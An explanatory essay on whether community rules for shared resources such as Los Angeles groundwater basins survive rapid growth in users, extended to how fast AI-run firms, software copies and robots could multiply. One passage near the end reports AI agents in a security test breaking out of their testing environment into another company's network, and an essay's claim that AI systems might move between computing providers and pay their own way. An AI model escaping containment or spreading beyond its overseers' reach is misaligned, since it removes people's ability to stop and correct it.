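If each user makes the same number of checks, the chance that a user is inspected does not depend on how many users there are. In the example above, 100 inspections among 250 users come to 0.4 per user. If 2,000 users each make 0.4 checks a year, they make 800 in total, and each user's chance of being inspected is still 40 percent.

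This is a strong argument against the idea that growth must defeat monitoring, and it doesn't require every newcomer to help immediately. If the penalty is 20 times the gain, deterrence lasts until seven-eighths of users make no checks. If newcomers take two years to learn the rules, the dilution formula gives an untaught share of 58 percent when the group doubles every year, which is below that limit, so the system holds. When the group doubles every month, the share rises to 94 percent and the system fails. It also fails with yearly doubling if newcomers can learn only from people who already know the rules.

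However, mutual monitoring works only if users can see what others take, and each may be tempted to leave it to somebody else. Governments can also suppress it. Dietz and colleagues point out in *The Drama of the Commons* that when states nationalised shared resources, they often made it illegal for local people to keep protecting them.

Pumpers in Los Angeles could not watch each other's wells, so they agreed to share records of how much water they pumped. Under settlements that began in 1944, each pumper in three basins reports its yearly total to a court-appointed official, the watermaster, and receives a list of what everyone else pumped. Several agencies cross-check the figures, and the watermaster may calibrate any meter. The rights holders pay two-thirds of the watermaster's budget and can ask the court for a replacement.

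The watermaster leaves punishment to the pumpers, any of whom can take an offender to court. In the early years of the West Basin agreement, the Moneta Water Company pumped more than its share for a couple of years. The watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to its activities, and the company soon complied. Ostrom found that infractions were insignificant over a combined 107 years in the three basins.

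In 1985, monitoring cost $3.00 per acre-foot (about 1,230 cubic metres) in the Raymond Basin and $2.40 in the West Basin. Imported water cost over $100 more per acre-foot than groundwater, so monitoring took up less than 3 percent of the saving from using groundwater. But the users were mostly cities and companies with engineers and accounts, and 19 of them pumped about 85 percent of the West Basin's water. Thousands of small farmers would find it much harder to trust a list of each other's figures.

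### How long three basins took to agree

The Los Angeles settlements also provide a rare measurement of how long people need to make rules. Ostrom attended the meetings and interviewed participants around 1960, while many of the changes were under way.

| Basin | Pumpers involved | Pumping first exceeded the safe yield | First joint or public response | Lawsuit | First binding limit | Cost of the settlement |
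|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 32 | 1913 | 1914 | 1937 | 1944 | about $300,000 |
| West | about 500 | 1920 | 1943 | 1945 | 1954 | about $3 million |
| Central | about 750 | 1942 | 1950 | 1962 | 1962 | about $450,000 |

The pumpers first limited their pumping 20 to 34 years after overpumping began and 11 to 30 years after the first response. California law caused some of the delay. An owner who sued while the basin still had surplus water would lose and pay the costs. If an owner waited more than five years after the surplus ran out, the other side might have gained a permanent right by taking the water openly. Nobody knew the safe yield or how much others pumped, so owners couldn't tell whether it was too early or too late to sue. Lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

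In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much water as all the other users combined. In 1914 it began soaking floodwater into the ground at its own expense. In the 1930s it asked the other users to cut back with it, and when they refused, it sued. The court's referee took until 1943 to report that the parties were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could supply 21,900.

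The parties then agreed within months, and Ostrom uses a simplified example to explain why. Landowners were pumping about 12,000 acre-feet for use on their own land, and cities and water companies were pumping about 18,000 for use elsewhere. Everyone accepted that the total had to fall to about 22,000. If the judge put the cities and companies first, the landowners would keep only 4,000. If he put the landowners first, the cities and companies would keep only 10,000. Cutting everyone by the same percentage would leave the landowners about 8,800 and the cities and companies about 13,200. Each side feared the worse outcome and a long trial, so they chose the proportional cut. All but one of the parties eventually signed.

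The West Basin's pumpers could copy that formula but still took longer. The referee's staff had to trace the past pumping of some 500 parties, which took at least four years. They estimated the safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet, but pumping reached 90,000 by 1952. Few owners could survive a cut of two-thirds, so a committee spent two years looking for a smaller one. It found that pumpers could manage a cut of 25 to 30 percent. To reassure those who feared being the only ones to cut back, the committee made the agreement binding only if the holders of 80 percent of the rights signed.

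Growth in claims during the talks made a solution harder to reach. By the committee's estimates, the amount that pumpers could claim based on past use rose from about 44,000 acre-feet in 1944 to 64,000 in 1949. That is about 7.5 percent a year, close to the rate at which nets multiplied at Mawelle. The committee used the 1949 figures because a smaller cut was easier to accept. This choice favoured owners who had increased their pumping after the lawsuit began. The California Water Service Company, one of the firms that had sued, had held its pumping steady and ended up with a smaller share. It refused to sign but kept to its allocation. Expecting a limit can encourage a rush, as it did with Newfoundland's fishing licences.

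The Central Basin had the most pumpers, yet it settled fastest once it went to court, reaching an interim agreement in ten months. Its pumpers had watched their neighbours, hired a private engineering firm to collect the facts beforehand, and left very small users out of the case. They also acted when a 20 percent cut in pumping was enough. The speed of rule-making therefore depends less on the number of users than on preparation. But the preparation took twelve years, counting from the founding of the pumpers' association in 1950.

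Eleven or twelve years is about a third of the doubling time for a community that grows by 2 percent a year, and slightly more than one doubling time at Mawelle's pace. If users doubled every year, 500 pumpers would become about a million in eleven years. The time needed to make rules varies. An emergency might shorten it, and a simple ban on new wells needs no agreement about how to share the water. But these three basins all succeeded, had courts that could force a decision and could afford the lawyers, so they probably understate the usual delay. Many other California basins waited much longer. The state didn't pass a general groundwater law until 2014, and that law set deadlines around 2040.

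### Whether new wells were already barred

None of the three basins barred newcomers until the settlement that limited pumping. Once the court had divided the permitted total among the existing pumpers, anyone else had to buy rights from one of them. Some newcomers pumped without rights, and the courts stopped them until they bought some. New pumpers therefore replaced old ones instead of adding to the total. In the Raymond Basin, the number of active pumpers fell to 17 as small owners sold to water companies that valued the rights more highly.

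Los Angeles also issued no rights beyond the fixed totals, which avoided the loss of value that weakens enforcement in Copeland and Taylor's model. Owners therefore had good reason to protect the rights they held.

The city of Hawthorne resisted limits on its pumping for years because it lay inland, thought itself safe from seawater and believed that a city's needs should come before those of industry. By 1960 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than the West Basin's interim agreement would have allowed, which saved it at least $100,000. The water level beneath the city kept falling while levels elsewhere in the basin rose. Hawthorne appealed the final judgment of 1961, lost and cut back. Voluntary agreement had covered more than four-fifths of the water rights, and a court was needed to bind the remaining holders.

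The pumping limits alone did not balance the West Basin, because the final judgment allowed 64,065 acre-feet a year, more than twice the safe yield. Pumping at this rate was possible because the pumpers had begun to import water, and engineers could refill the basin and inject fresh water along the coast to keep out seawater. The pumpers had a strong reason to pay for this, since replacing the basin's storage with water towers would have cost about $3 billion. William Blomquist, a doctoral student of Ostrom's who went back to the basins in the 1980s, found the institutions still working and the aquifers in much better condition.

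A community with no other source of water would have had to cut pumping much more. Its members would probably have found it much harder to agree, since the West Basin's pumpers had firmly rejected a cut of two-thirds.

### The record in other countries

Jasechko and colleagues compared these cases with a much wider record. They grouped their monitoring wells into 1,693 aquifer systems, in countries that account for about three-quarters of global groundwater pumping. Since 2000, water levels have fallen by more than 10 centimetres a year in 36 percent of these systems and by more than half a metre a year in 12 percent. They have risen by more than 10 centimetres a year in only 6 percent.

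Records for 542 systems go back to 1980. In 30 percent of these, groundwater levels fell from 1980 to 2000 and have fallen faster since. Random variation alone would have produced this pattern in about 12.5 percent. The decline slowed in another 20 percent and reversed in 16 percent, while levels rose in both periods in 13 percent. In the remaining fifth or so, levels rose before 2000 and have fallen since.

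These figures are good evidence that many places have failed to limit pumping in time, but weaker evidence that new users caused the failure. Jasechko and colleagues measured water levels and did not count wells or owners. More than four-fifths of the systems with accelerating declines also received less rain than before, which reduces the supply and leads farmers to pump more. Farming clearly matters too, since levels are falling by more than half a metre a year in 17 percent of the systems where crops cover over a fifth of the land, and in under 1 percent of those with almost no crops. But an existing farmer who switches to a thirstier crop can have the same effect on water levels as a new user.

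Bangkok is the clearest case in which rules reversed a decline. Groundwater levels there fell in the late twentieth century and rose in the early twenty-first, after the authorities introduced pumping fees and well licences. Fees give existing users a reason to pump less, and licences let officials refuse new users. In Saudi Arabia's Eastern Saq aquifer, policies to reduce farmers' demand may have helped slow the decline, though the level is still falling. Two other recoveries came mainly from additional water. Iran brought water from a dam to the Abbas-e Sharghi basin, and managers west of Tucson, Arizona, deliberately refilled the aquifer. These methods don't require a ban on new wells, but they do need spare water from somewhere else.

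Jasechko (2026), in *Global cases of groundwater recovery after interventions*, reviewed 67 aquifers whose levels rose after a long decline. Policy changes, deliberate refilling and a switch to other sources all contributed. According to UC Santa Barbara Marine Science Institute's *How Some Regions Are Winning the Battle Against Groundwater Depletion*, most of these places drew on another source of water, and recovery typically took a combination of measures. The review covers only recoveries, so it can't show how often the same measures fail.

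Recovery is also slow. In the 2024 study, falling aquifers dropped by an average of 20 centimetres a year, while rising ones gained only 5. At those rates, if a community took 20 years to reach agreement, as the Central Basin did, its aquifer would fall 4 metres and need another 80 years to recover.

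## How often growth in users has broken community rules

Mawelle's nets and the West Basin's pumping claims both multiplied while people were still looking for a limit. Such cases can show how growth in users defeats a community's rules, but not how often. To measure that, someone would have to code many communities in the same way and record how fast each one grew. Researchers have assembled several large collections of cases since Ostrom published her design principles in 1990, but they mostly wanted to learn which rules are associated with success. They therefore recorded boundaries, monitoring and penalties and paid little attention to growth.

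### What the large collections recorded

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that tested Ostrom's design principles, some without mentioning her list. The review drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies. It counted a case as a success if the study's author reported good long-term management of the resource, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. It left the outcome blank if the author was ambiguous. It then recorded whether the community met each principle.

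The principle most relevant to entry is a clear definition of who may use the resource. Cox and colleagues could code both this principle and the outcome for 63 cases.

| | Clear who may use the resource | Not clear |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 31 | 2 |
| Failures | 8 | 22 |

Communities with a clear boundary succeeded in 31 of 39 cases, compared with 2 of 24 for communities without one. This very strong association is what we would expect if open entry ruins shared resources. But a community with a clear boundary can still admit many newcomers, as the Galápagos did with its register of fishers, and one with a vague boundary may have none. The table also can't show whether the unclear boundaries came before the failures. A community whose rules are failing may stop turning people away, and an author who knows that a forest is gone may be more likely to call its boundaries unclear.

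Cox and colleagues describe no variable for growth in the number of users, though such growth appears in some of the underlying reports. At Chilika Lake in eastern India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete for access in the 1990s, and four community members were shot in the violence of 1999. Cox and colleagues use the case to illustrate what happens when users lack a good way to settle disputes.

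Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the same cases: 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries. Teams of three reread each case using a different definition of success, which required no ecological decline and no problems of conflict or trust. By that definition, 39 communities succeeded and 30 failed. Like Cox and colleagues, they split the eight principles into eleven conditions. Successful communities met 8.7 conditions on average, and failed ones met 4.3.

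They also looked for combinations of conditions that go with success. Eleven yes-or-no conditions allow 2,048 combinations, but only 27 cases had information on all eleven. So they ran the analysis two more times, first treating every condition with missing information as absent and then as present, to see which results held. For every type of resource, the two conditions that stood out were rules that fit local circumstances and benefits in proportion to what each user puts in. Clear membership seemed to matter more for resources that move around, such as tuna, and monitoring for those that stay in one place.

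Among communities that met fewer than six of the eleven conditions, about 30 percent of irrigation systems, 20 percent of forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Growth in users is not one of the conditions, so the study can't show whether the successful communities coped with a rush of newcomers or never had one.

The largest of these collections covers only fisheries. Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011), in *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, scored 130 fisheries that governments and fishers managed together. The eight outcomes they scored ranged from the community's say in decisions to the abundance and price of fish. Forty percent did well on at least six outcomes, 25 percent on four or five, 18 percent on two or three, and 17 percent on one or none. The factors in the title are leadership, social capital (roughly, trust and ties among the fishers)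 and incentives, but not the pace of entry. The sample also leaves out any fishery that newcomers emptied before joint management began.

### Thirty-three conditions and thirty cases

Even if these researchers had recorded growth, they would have had trouble separating its effect from those of other factors. *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability* (Agrawal, 2002) compares three influential books on shared resources, by Robert Wade, Ostrom, and Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau. Together the books list 36 conditions for success, or 24 after Agrawal merged the duplicates. None of the three discusses population in its conclusions. Agrawal suggests this is because the books were meant to show that local institutions matter, and other scholars had already written a great deal about population, markets and the state.

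He adds further conditions from the wider literature, including "gradual change in levels of demand", which brings the total to 33. He thinks the full number is between 30 and 40. With 33 conditions, there are 528 pairs that might interact, but the best-known studies usually have no more than 15 to 30 cases. He also asks researchers to study how fast population and market pressures change, as well as how high they are.

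Growth in users usually comes with a road, which also brings traders, higher prices and new equipment. Families who used to cut wood only for their own stoves can now sell it, so they have a reason to cut more. Agrawal points out that markets also weaken one of the reasons for sharing, because a family that can borrow or buy food in a bad year depends less on its neighbours. Both changes can undermine a community's rules even if nobody new arrives. In work cited by Cox and colleagues, Pranab Bardhan studied 48 irrigation communities in south India and found less cooperation where communities had stronger links to towns and markets. At Mawelle, the number of nets grew just as a new road opened up the market. We would need to compare many more villages, some with a road and some without, to tell how much of the trouble came from the nets.

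Comparisons can also mislead because the condition of a resource affects how people manage it and how many people use it. Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that forests with a guard were in worse condition than forests without one. They concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Growth in users could look less harmful than it is, because people move to places where the fishing is good. A simple comparison might therefore find fast growth alongside healthy stocks, at least for the first few years.

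### Evidence that rules can survive growth

Agrawal writes that many scholars think population growth has an enormous effect on the environment, while a smaller but vocal group thinks the effect is far more limited. He places Ostrom and George Varughese, who studied forests in the hills of Nepal, in the second group.

Some of the best evidence for the second view comes from Kumaon, where villagers felled their neighbours' oaks after the government opened the forests in 1925. Agrawal and Gautam Yadama studied forest councils in 275 rural communities there in the 1990s. They found that local institutions are critical to how population and economic pressure affect a forest. In one of their strongest results, forests were in better condition where the council had paid a guard for more months. The study of 95 forests found the opposite relation between guards and forest condition, which makes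 this evidence less conclusive, but the larger study at least includes population among its variables.

Newcomers also make a group more varied, and the effect of variety varies with circumstances. *Knowledge and Questions After 15 Years of Research* (Stern, Dietz and colleagues, 2002) reports Shui Yan Tang's finding that differences among irrigation users were associated with poor performance in systems that government agencies ran, but not in systems that the users ran themselves. Apparently some communities found ways of sharing water and costs that very different people could accept.

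The research on group size is similarly mixed. Stern and colleagues conclude that, depending on the setting, larger groups may do better than smaller ones, do worse, or do better up to a certain size and worse beyond it. Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal offer a reason for the last pattern. A village can't hire half a guard, so if a guard costs 1,000 a year and each household will pay up to 20, the village needs at least 50 households to hire one. As the group grows further, it becomes harder to keep members from taking more than they should. Agrawal and Goyal tested this explanation on 28 cases in Kumaon. If they are right, a hamlet that grows from 40 households to 60 could end up with better enforcement.

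Like the irrigation studies by Tang and Lam, most of these studies compare groups of different sizes at a single point in time. A large group may have taken a century to reach its size, adjusting its rules as it grew.

Growth might even strengthen rules. As an example of what researchers could test, Agrawal sketches a causal chain in which population pressure makes people depend more heavily on a resource, and those who depend on it heavily and can't easily move away then write stricter rules and enforce them harder. This fits the Swiss and Japanese villages that strictly limit use. It also fits Ostrom's argument that users organise once scarcity becomes visible, if growth leaves them time.

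Some lasting communities don't keep a fixed list of members. Herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, use overlapping grazing zones and negotiate access as needed. Critics of Ostrom's first principle cite arrangements like this one, but Cox and colleagues note that several of those critics don't favour open access either.

### Why these studies don't give a failure rate

The collections don't give a single failure rate, because the share of failures depends on which cases are counted and how failure is defined. Of the 69 cases that Baggio and colleagues recoded, 30 were failures, or 43 percent. In the study by Cox and colleagues, the share varies by principle because different reports left out different facts. Failures made up 24 percent of the cases that they could code for accountable monitors and 53 percent of those that they could code for graduated penalties. Among the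 fisheries that Gutiérrez and colleagues scored, 17 percent failed if failure means doing well on at most one outcome, 35 percent if it means at most three, and 60 percent if it means fewer than six.

A better definition would not solve the problem, because nobody drew these cases at random. Researchers pick places that interest them, and Agrawal notes a tendency to pick successes for single case studies. Communities that fell apart long ago may have left no records, while a spectacular collapse attracts attention. If researchers report a share $s_F$ of all failures and a share $s_S$ of all successes, then

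$$\text{odds of failure in the sample} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{s_F}{s_S}.$$

Suppose that 1,000 communities grow quickly and 300 of them fail, a true failure rate of 30 percent. If researchers write up 5 percent of the failures and 10 percent of the successes, their collection will contain 15 failures and 70 successes, a failure rate of 18 percent. If they instead write up 10 percent of the failures and 5 percent of the successes, the rate in their collection will be 46 percent.

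The same formula shows how biased the selection of cases would have to be for failure to be nearly certain. Suppose a collection of 63 fast-growing communities contained 30 failures, the same split as in the table of boundaries. The true failure rate could still be 95 percent, but only if each success were about 21 times as likely as each failure to be included. That seems implausible for fisheries of the past fifty years, because their collapses made the news. It is more plausible for villages that broke up before anyone kept records of them.

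A shared resource can also stop being shared without being ruined. If users divide a pasture into private fields, the grass may still be in good condition. In England, landowners enclosed the commons. According to Agrawal, Netting, who studied Törbel, seems to have assumed that growing scarcity leads people to replace common property with more precise arrangements.

The studies also don't measure failure over any fixed period. Cox and colleagues sometimes counted one community twice, for example as a historical success and as a modern case struggling with a new timber market. A community that kept its forest for 300 years and then lost it over the next 20 would count as one success and one failure, a failure rate of 50 percent, even though it failed only once in 32 decades.

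We could still use collections like these for the narrower question of whether a clear boundary goes with success. In the table of boundaries, the odds of success are 31 to 8 with a clear boundary and 2 to 22 without one, a ratio of about 43. If researchers had written up failures only half as often as successes, we would need to double the failures in both columns, and the ratio would stay the same. Medical researchers rely on the same arithmetic when they compare patients with a rare disease to healthy people. The arithmetic works as long as the choice of cases didn't also depend on the boundary.

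Researchers could code the published case reports for growth in users and estimate how much fast growth raises the odds of failure. Agrawal recommends reusing old case studies in roughly this way. The estimate would tell us more than the present coding can, although it would not be a failure rate, and roads and prices would still confound it.

### How fast users have multiplied

Where somebody did keep count, growth was quick by the standards of village life but took years to double the numbers.

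| Place | What grew | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mawelle | beach seines | 1933–1945 | about 10 years |
| West Basin | claims to groundwater | 1944–1949 | about 9 years |
| Newfoundland | registered fishers | 1974–1980 | about 5 years |
| Maine | sea urchin landings | 1987–1993 | about 15 months |

Only the Newfoundland figures are counts of people, and most of those people were not fishing. The Maine figure is for catch, which can rise faster than the number of divers. Harvesting groups and their gear appear to have doubled in five to ten years during well-documented booms, and the pressure on one resource appears to have doubled in a little over a year. Many communities, such as Marseille's fishers, took in newcomers more slowly. The online forums probably grew faster than any of these places, but their members were not using up a fish stock or an aquifer.

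These four cases are too few to generalize from, and they were included because counts exist for them. Even so, their outcomes differ. The West Basin's pumpers reached a binding limit despite the rush of claims, with the help of a court and imported water.

Nothing in this record shows what would happen to a shared fishery or aquifer if its users doubled every month, and extending a trend from the slower cases wouldn't settle it. Suppose a good study found failure rates of 20 percent in communities that grow by 2 percent a year, 30 percent at 7 percent growth, and 45 percent at 15 percent growth. A straight line through those points reaches certain failure at about 44 percent growth, which means doubling in just under two years. But a curve that levels off at 60 percent, perhaps because the remaining communities can stop admitting new users, fits the same points to within three percentage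 points. For monthly doubling, the line predicts certain failure and the curve predicts a 60 percent failure rate, and no realistic number of case studies would be enough to tell which is right.

To choose between them, we need to know what goes wrong as growth speeds up. Stern and colleagues propose, partly as speculation, that the characteristics of users and resources matter mainly because they make it easier or harder to monitor people and enforce rules. If so, very fast entry should be ruinous where each new user has to be watched separately, or where people need a decade to agree on a limit. We have no reason under this model to expect rules to fail in a community that can easily count and refuse new users, however quickly they come.

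## How quickly firms could copy themselves

No fishery or aquifer on record has had its number of users double every month. Whether copied firms could multiply that fast depends on what is being copied. A firm run by AI consists of software, a legal entity and, if it makes physical goods, buildings and machines connected to power and water. These can be copied at very different speeds, and not all of them put pressure on a river or an airshed.

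### Software, companies and plant

| What multiplies | Time for one more | Main limits | Direct use of air, water and heat-shedding capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running software | seconds | chips and electricity | through the power and cooling it needs |
| Legal entities | hours to weeks | company law | none |
| Plant | months to years | machines, materials, land and permits | through everything it takes in and gives off |

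Heat-shedding capacity is the ability of the surroundings to carry waste heat away. Suppose that a region has $p$ plants that each use an amount $u$ of some shared resource, and $c$ running copies of software that each use $e$. Total use is

$$U = pu + ce.$$

The number of companies doesn't appear in this formula. Ten plants draw the same amount of water whether they belong to one company or ten.

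The number of companies can therefore overstate or understate how much firms have built. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split one business into many companies with little money in each. The number of registered companies would then rise sharply even if nobody had built anything. Conversely, a single firm could open a thousand plants and still count as one user.

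Software can multiply in seconds only while there are idle computers to run it. Suppose that each running copy needs one kilowatt and that a firm starts with 1,000 copies, which use one megawatt. If the number doubles every month, after ten months the firm has about a million copies, which use 1,024 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. By then it needs new data centres and power stations, and it can add copies only as fast as builders can finish them.

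### Why firms might start to copy themselves

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that successful companies don't reproduce because they consist of people, whom nobody can duplicate. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) quotes him and argues that AI would remove this obstacle. Once an AI system could do an excellent engineer's job, a firm could run thousands of copies with the same skill and judgement, and pay only for the computing. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together, or a manager to supervise every project, and collect what the copies learned in one central system. A group of AIs that ran one good factory could then serve as the template for a new firm.

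Patel is only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms would work. He assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can, and the only limit he considers on the number of copies is computing power. He gives a plausible reason why a shortage of expertise might stop holding firms back, but doesn't address how long it takes to build a factory.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) reach a similar view in *An Economy of AI Agents*, drawing on the economics of organisations. Human firms stop growing partly because people pass on knowledge slowly and need supervision, since most would rather not work. AI agents might have neither problem. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms working across many industries. The paper doesn't estimate how fast this would happen. If it is right, copying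 may produce fewer companies, each with many more plants.

### How fast automated industry could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the speed of physical growth from US government accounts of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017 and what equipment they held. Binder uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which these industries could expand if they reinvested their output.

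A version with one industry shows the reasoning. Suppose that machines worth 100 make goods worth 130 a year, and that 50 of this goes on materials and on replacing worn-out machines. The other 80 can become new machines. If the owners reinvest it continuously, the stock of machines doubles in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.8} \approx 0.87 \text{ years},$$

or about ten months. Real economies grow far more slowly because new machines need new workers, so most output goes to consumption instead. Binder assumes that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost and can therefore also control robots. The economy could then manufacture its own workers.

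On these assumptions output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once Binder allows for construction delays. It doubles every 20 months if people consume half of what the economy makes, and in closer to two years if the economy doesn't use fossil fuels. Binder thinks output would grow faster than this, because factories designed for robots would work better than those American firms had in 2017. But the estimate leaves out the rising cost of digging up materials as the best deposits run out.

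These speeds apply to an economy that is already fully automated. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Industry's emissions and waste heat depend heavily on its energy use, so electricity generation is a better guide to early pressure on air and water than the number of robots.

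Robots themselves might multiply faster. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. It earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If owners spent all the earnings on more robots, and factories could deliver them at once, the number of robots would double in six weeks or less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument from the return on investment, concluding that robots could double in months even if only their own earnings paid for new ones.

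However, that calculation leaves out the time needed to build factories. Earnings would also fall as robots became common, because their work would no longer sell for $30 an hour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours, so very fast self-copying is physically possible. But duckweed grows from sunlight, air and what is dissolved in the water, while a robot needs motors, gears and chips from many different suppliers.

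### What slows physical copying

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines these practical limits. A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, and 6 to 9 at best. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in the United States in 6 to 10 months.

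Building time limits how fast plants can copy themselves. Suppose that each plant starts $k$ copies as soon as it opens and that each copy takes a time $T$ to build. The number of plants is multiplied by $1 + k$ in every period $T$, so the doubling time is

$$\frac{T \ln 2}{\ln(1+k)}.$$

If building a plant takes eight months and each plant starts one copy, the number of plants doubles every eight months. If each starts three, it doubles every four months. Doubling every month would require each plant to start 255 copies at once, and to find the machines, land and permits for all of them.

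Parts can run short too. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, so that pace may not last. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire supply of reducers, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is about five doublings above the 2025 output.

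Suppliers can make more reducers, and Denain and Rivière expect them to. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Annual output would have to double every eight or nine months to grow from 16,000 to that range in five years. Denain and Rivière assume throughout that people run the factories. Robots that helped build other robots could speed up production later, once many were in use.

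A more sceptical argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find some tasks hard that people find easy, such as handling objects. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which computers can take over a cognitive task after about 11.5 years and a physical task after about 92. The gap is long because the example assumes that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing per hour of human work, and that the world's computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, computers could take over the two tasks after about 3 and 27 years. The example shows how physical work could lag far behind, but neither set of dates is a forecast.

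Binder disagrees with the premise, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and control needed to run a machine. He also considers what happens if people must still do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other tasks could then support a twentyfold expansion before labour ran short. That is only a little over four doublings, so a long expansion would run short of labour unless AI learned the remaining tasks along the way, as Binder expects.

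*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that for humanlike robots to match the number of people by 2050, their number would have to grow by 73.5 percent a year from 2025, doubling about every 15 months. It also distinguishes robots made in conventional factories from robots that make each other. Conventional factories could in principle produce that many robots without any robot building another.

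| What doubles | Doubling time | Source and kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots made per year | 6 months | Denain and Rivière, trend for 2022–2025 |
| Four-legged robots made per year | 10 months | Denain and Rivière, trend for 2022–2025 |
| Robotic arms made per year | about 8 years | Denain and Rivière, trend for 2022–2025 |
| Robots that pay for more robots | months | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculation that sets aside factory building |
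| Output of a fully automated economy | 1 to 2 years | Binder, calculation from 2017 data |
| Electricity during the transition | 4 years, then 2 | Binder, model |

Once firms can build plant with little human labour, a doubling time of six months to two years seems reasonable for it. Growth before that point would probably be slower. Maine's urchin landings doubled about every 15 months, which is within this range. Monthly doubling looks realistic for software and company registrations, but these estimates don't support it for plant across a whole economy.

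A single river could still become crowded with plants much faster than the economy grows. Suppose a country has 1,000 plants and builds another 1,000 in a year. If firms put 62 of the new plants in a valley that had 2, the number there doubles five times while the national total doubles once. Firms with the same software and data might well choose the same valley.

### Firms with few people in late 2026

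The closest thing to a self-copying plant in recent news is a laboratory described in the Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026). Two founders in Helsinki built two fully automated biotechnology labs, then told an AI agent to complete another. The agent manages a budget of about $500,000, buys instruments and instructs contractors. It uses what the founders learned from the earlier labs, so in a sense it is copying those labs. But the founders chose to build the new lab, and contractors work on it at the usual human pace.

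Other founders have stopped hiring. An investor told the newspaper about a start-up that has a drug in animal tests but no employees, and two men in London run a company in which agents work day and night on ten screens. These companies still have human founders, some of whom say that checking the agents' work is exhausting, so human attention limits how much the agents can do. Binder, who expects an industrial explosion, compares watching an AI system run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

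Company registrations are rising, but much more slowly than doubling every month. The number of new application software companies in Britain rose by 40 percent to 28,100 in the first half of 2026. At that yearly rate, the number would double in about two years. In the United States, weekly applications to form a business never averaged as many as 80,000 in the 15 years to 2019, and have nearly always exceeded 100,000 since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This comparison leaves out the years from 2020 to 2022, so it can't show that AI started the rise.

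AI laboratories already run many agents at once. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke out of their testing environment and into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages during the episode. This was only one test, so a laboratory's total could be much higher.

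Those agents did not copy themselves elsewhere. According to an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, stayed on OpenAI's computers, so staff could have switched the agents off. The essay adds that today's leading systems may already be able to move between computing providers and cover their own costs, but it gives no test results to support this judgement. It names the cost of computing as the only built-in limit on how far such agents could multiply.

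### What the law allows

An AI agent can already fill in the forms to register a company, but the law doesn't treat the agent as a person. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents have no system of identity and registration like the ones that let people and firms sign contracts and be sued for breaking them. They describe two ways to create one. The law could require every agent to be registered to an accountable person or company, or it could make the agent a legal person with assets that a court can seize.

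Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has drafted a law that goes some way towards the second option. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the law firm Fasken, describes the proposed "Artificial Intelligence Company". It would have an AI agent as its manager and would need no directors, executives or employees. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It would still need a member, broadly an owner, to supply its capital. The member could be a person or another company.

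According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the member would not be liable for the company's debts unless the member left it short of capital or used it to commit fraud or break the law. The company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. State officials would decide which companies to admit to a trial scheme, in which each test would generally last up to 24 months. The law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. As of late November 2026, the law was still a draft, awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027.

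The draft would require officials to approve each company, so companies could not multiply freely. Copying would be easier under a permanent version with automatic approval, especially if one company could be the member of the next, because no new person would then have to join.

Zucca's abstract raises a problem with relying on minimum capital. Suppose the law requires every AI company to hold $100,000. A company with 100 plants and $10 million can pay in full if one plant causes $5 million of pollution damage. But if its owner had put each plant in a separate company with the minimum capital, the victims could recover only $100,000 from the company at fault. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reject legal personhood for AI altogether, calling it unjustified and disastrous.

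### Ten doublings to a limit

Suppose a self-copying industry uses 0.1 percent of what a river, an airshed or some larger system can bear. If its use grows in proportion to its number of plants and nobody else's use changes, ten doublings multiply its use by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which takes it just past the limit.

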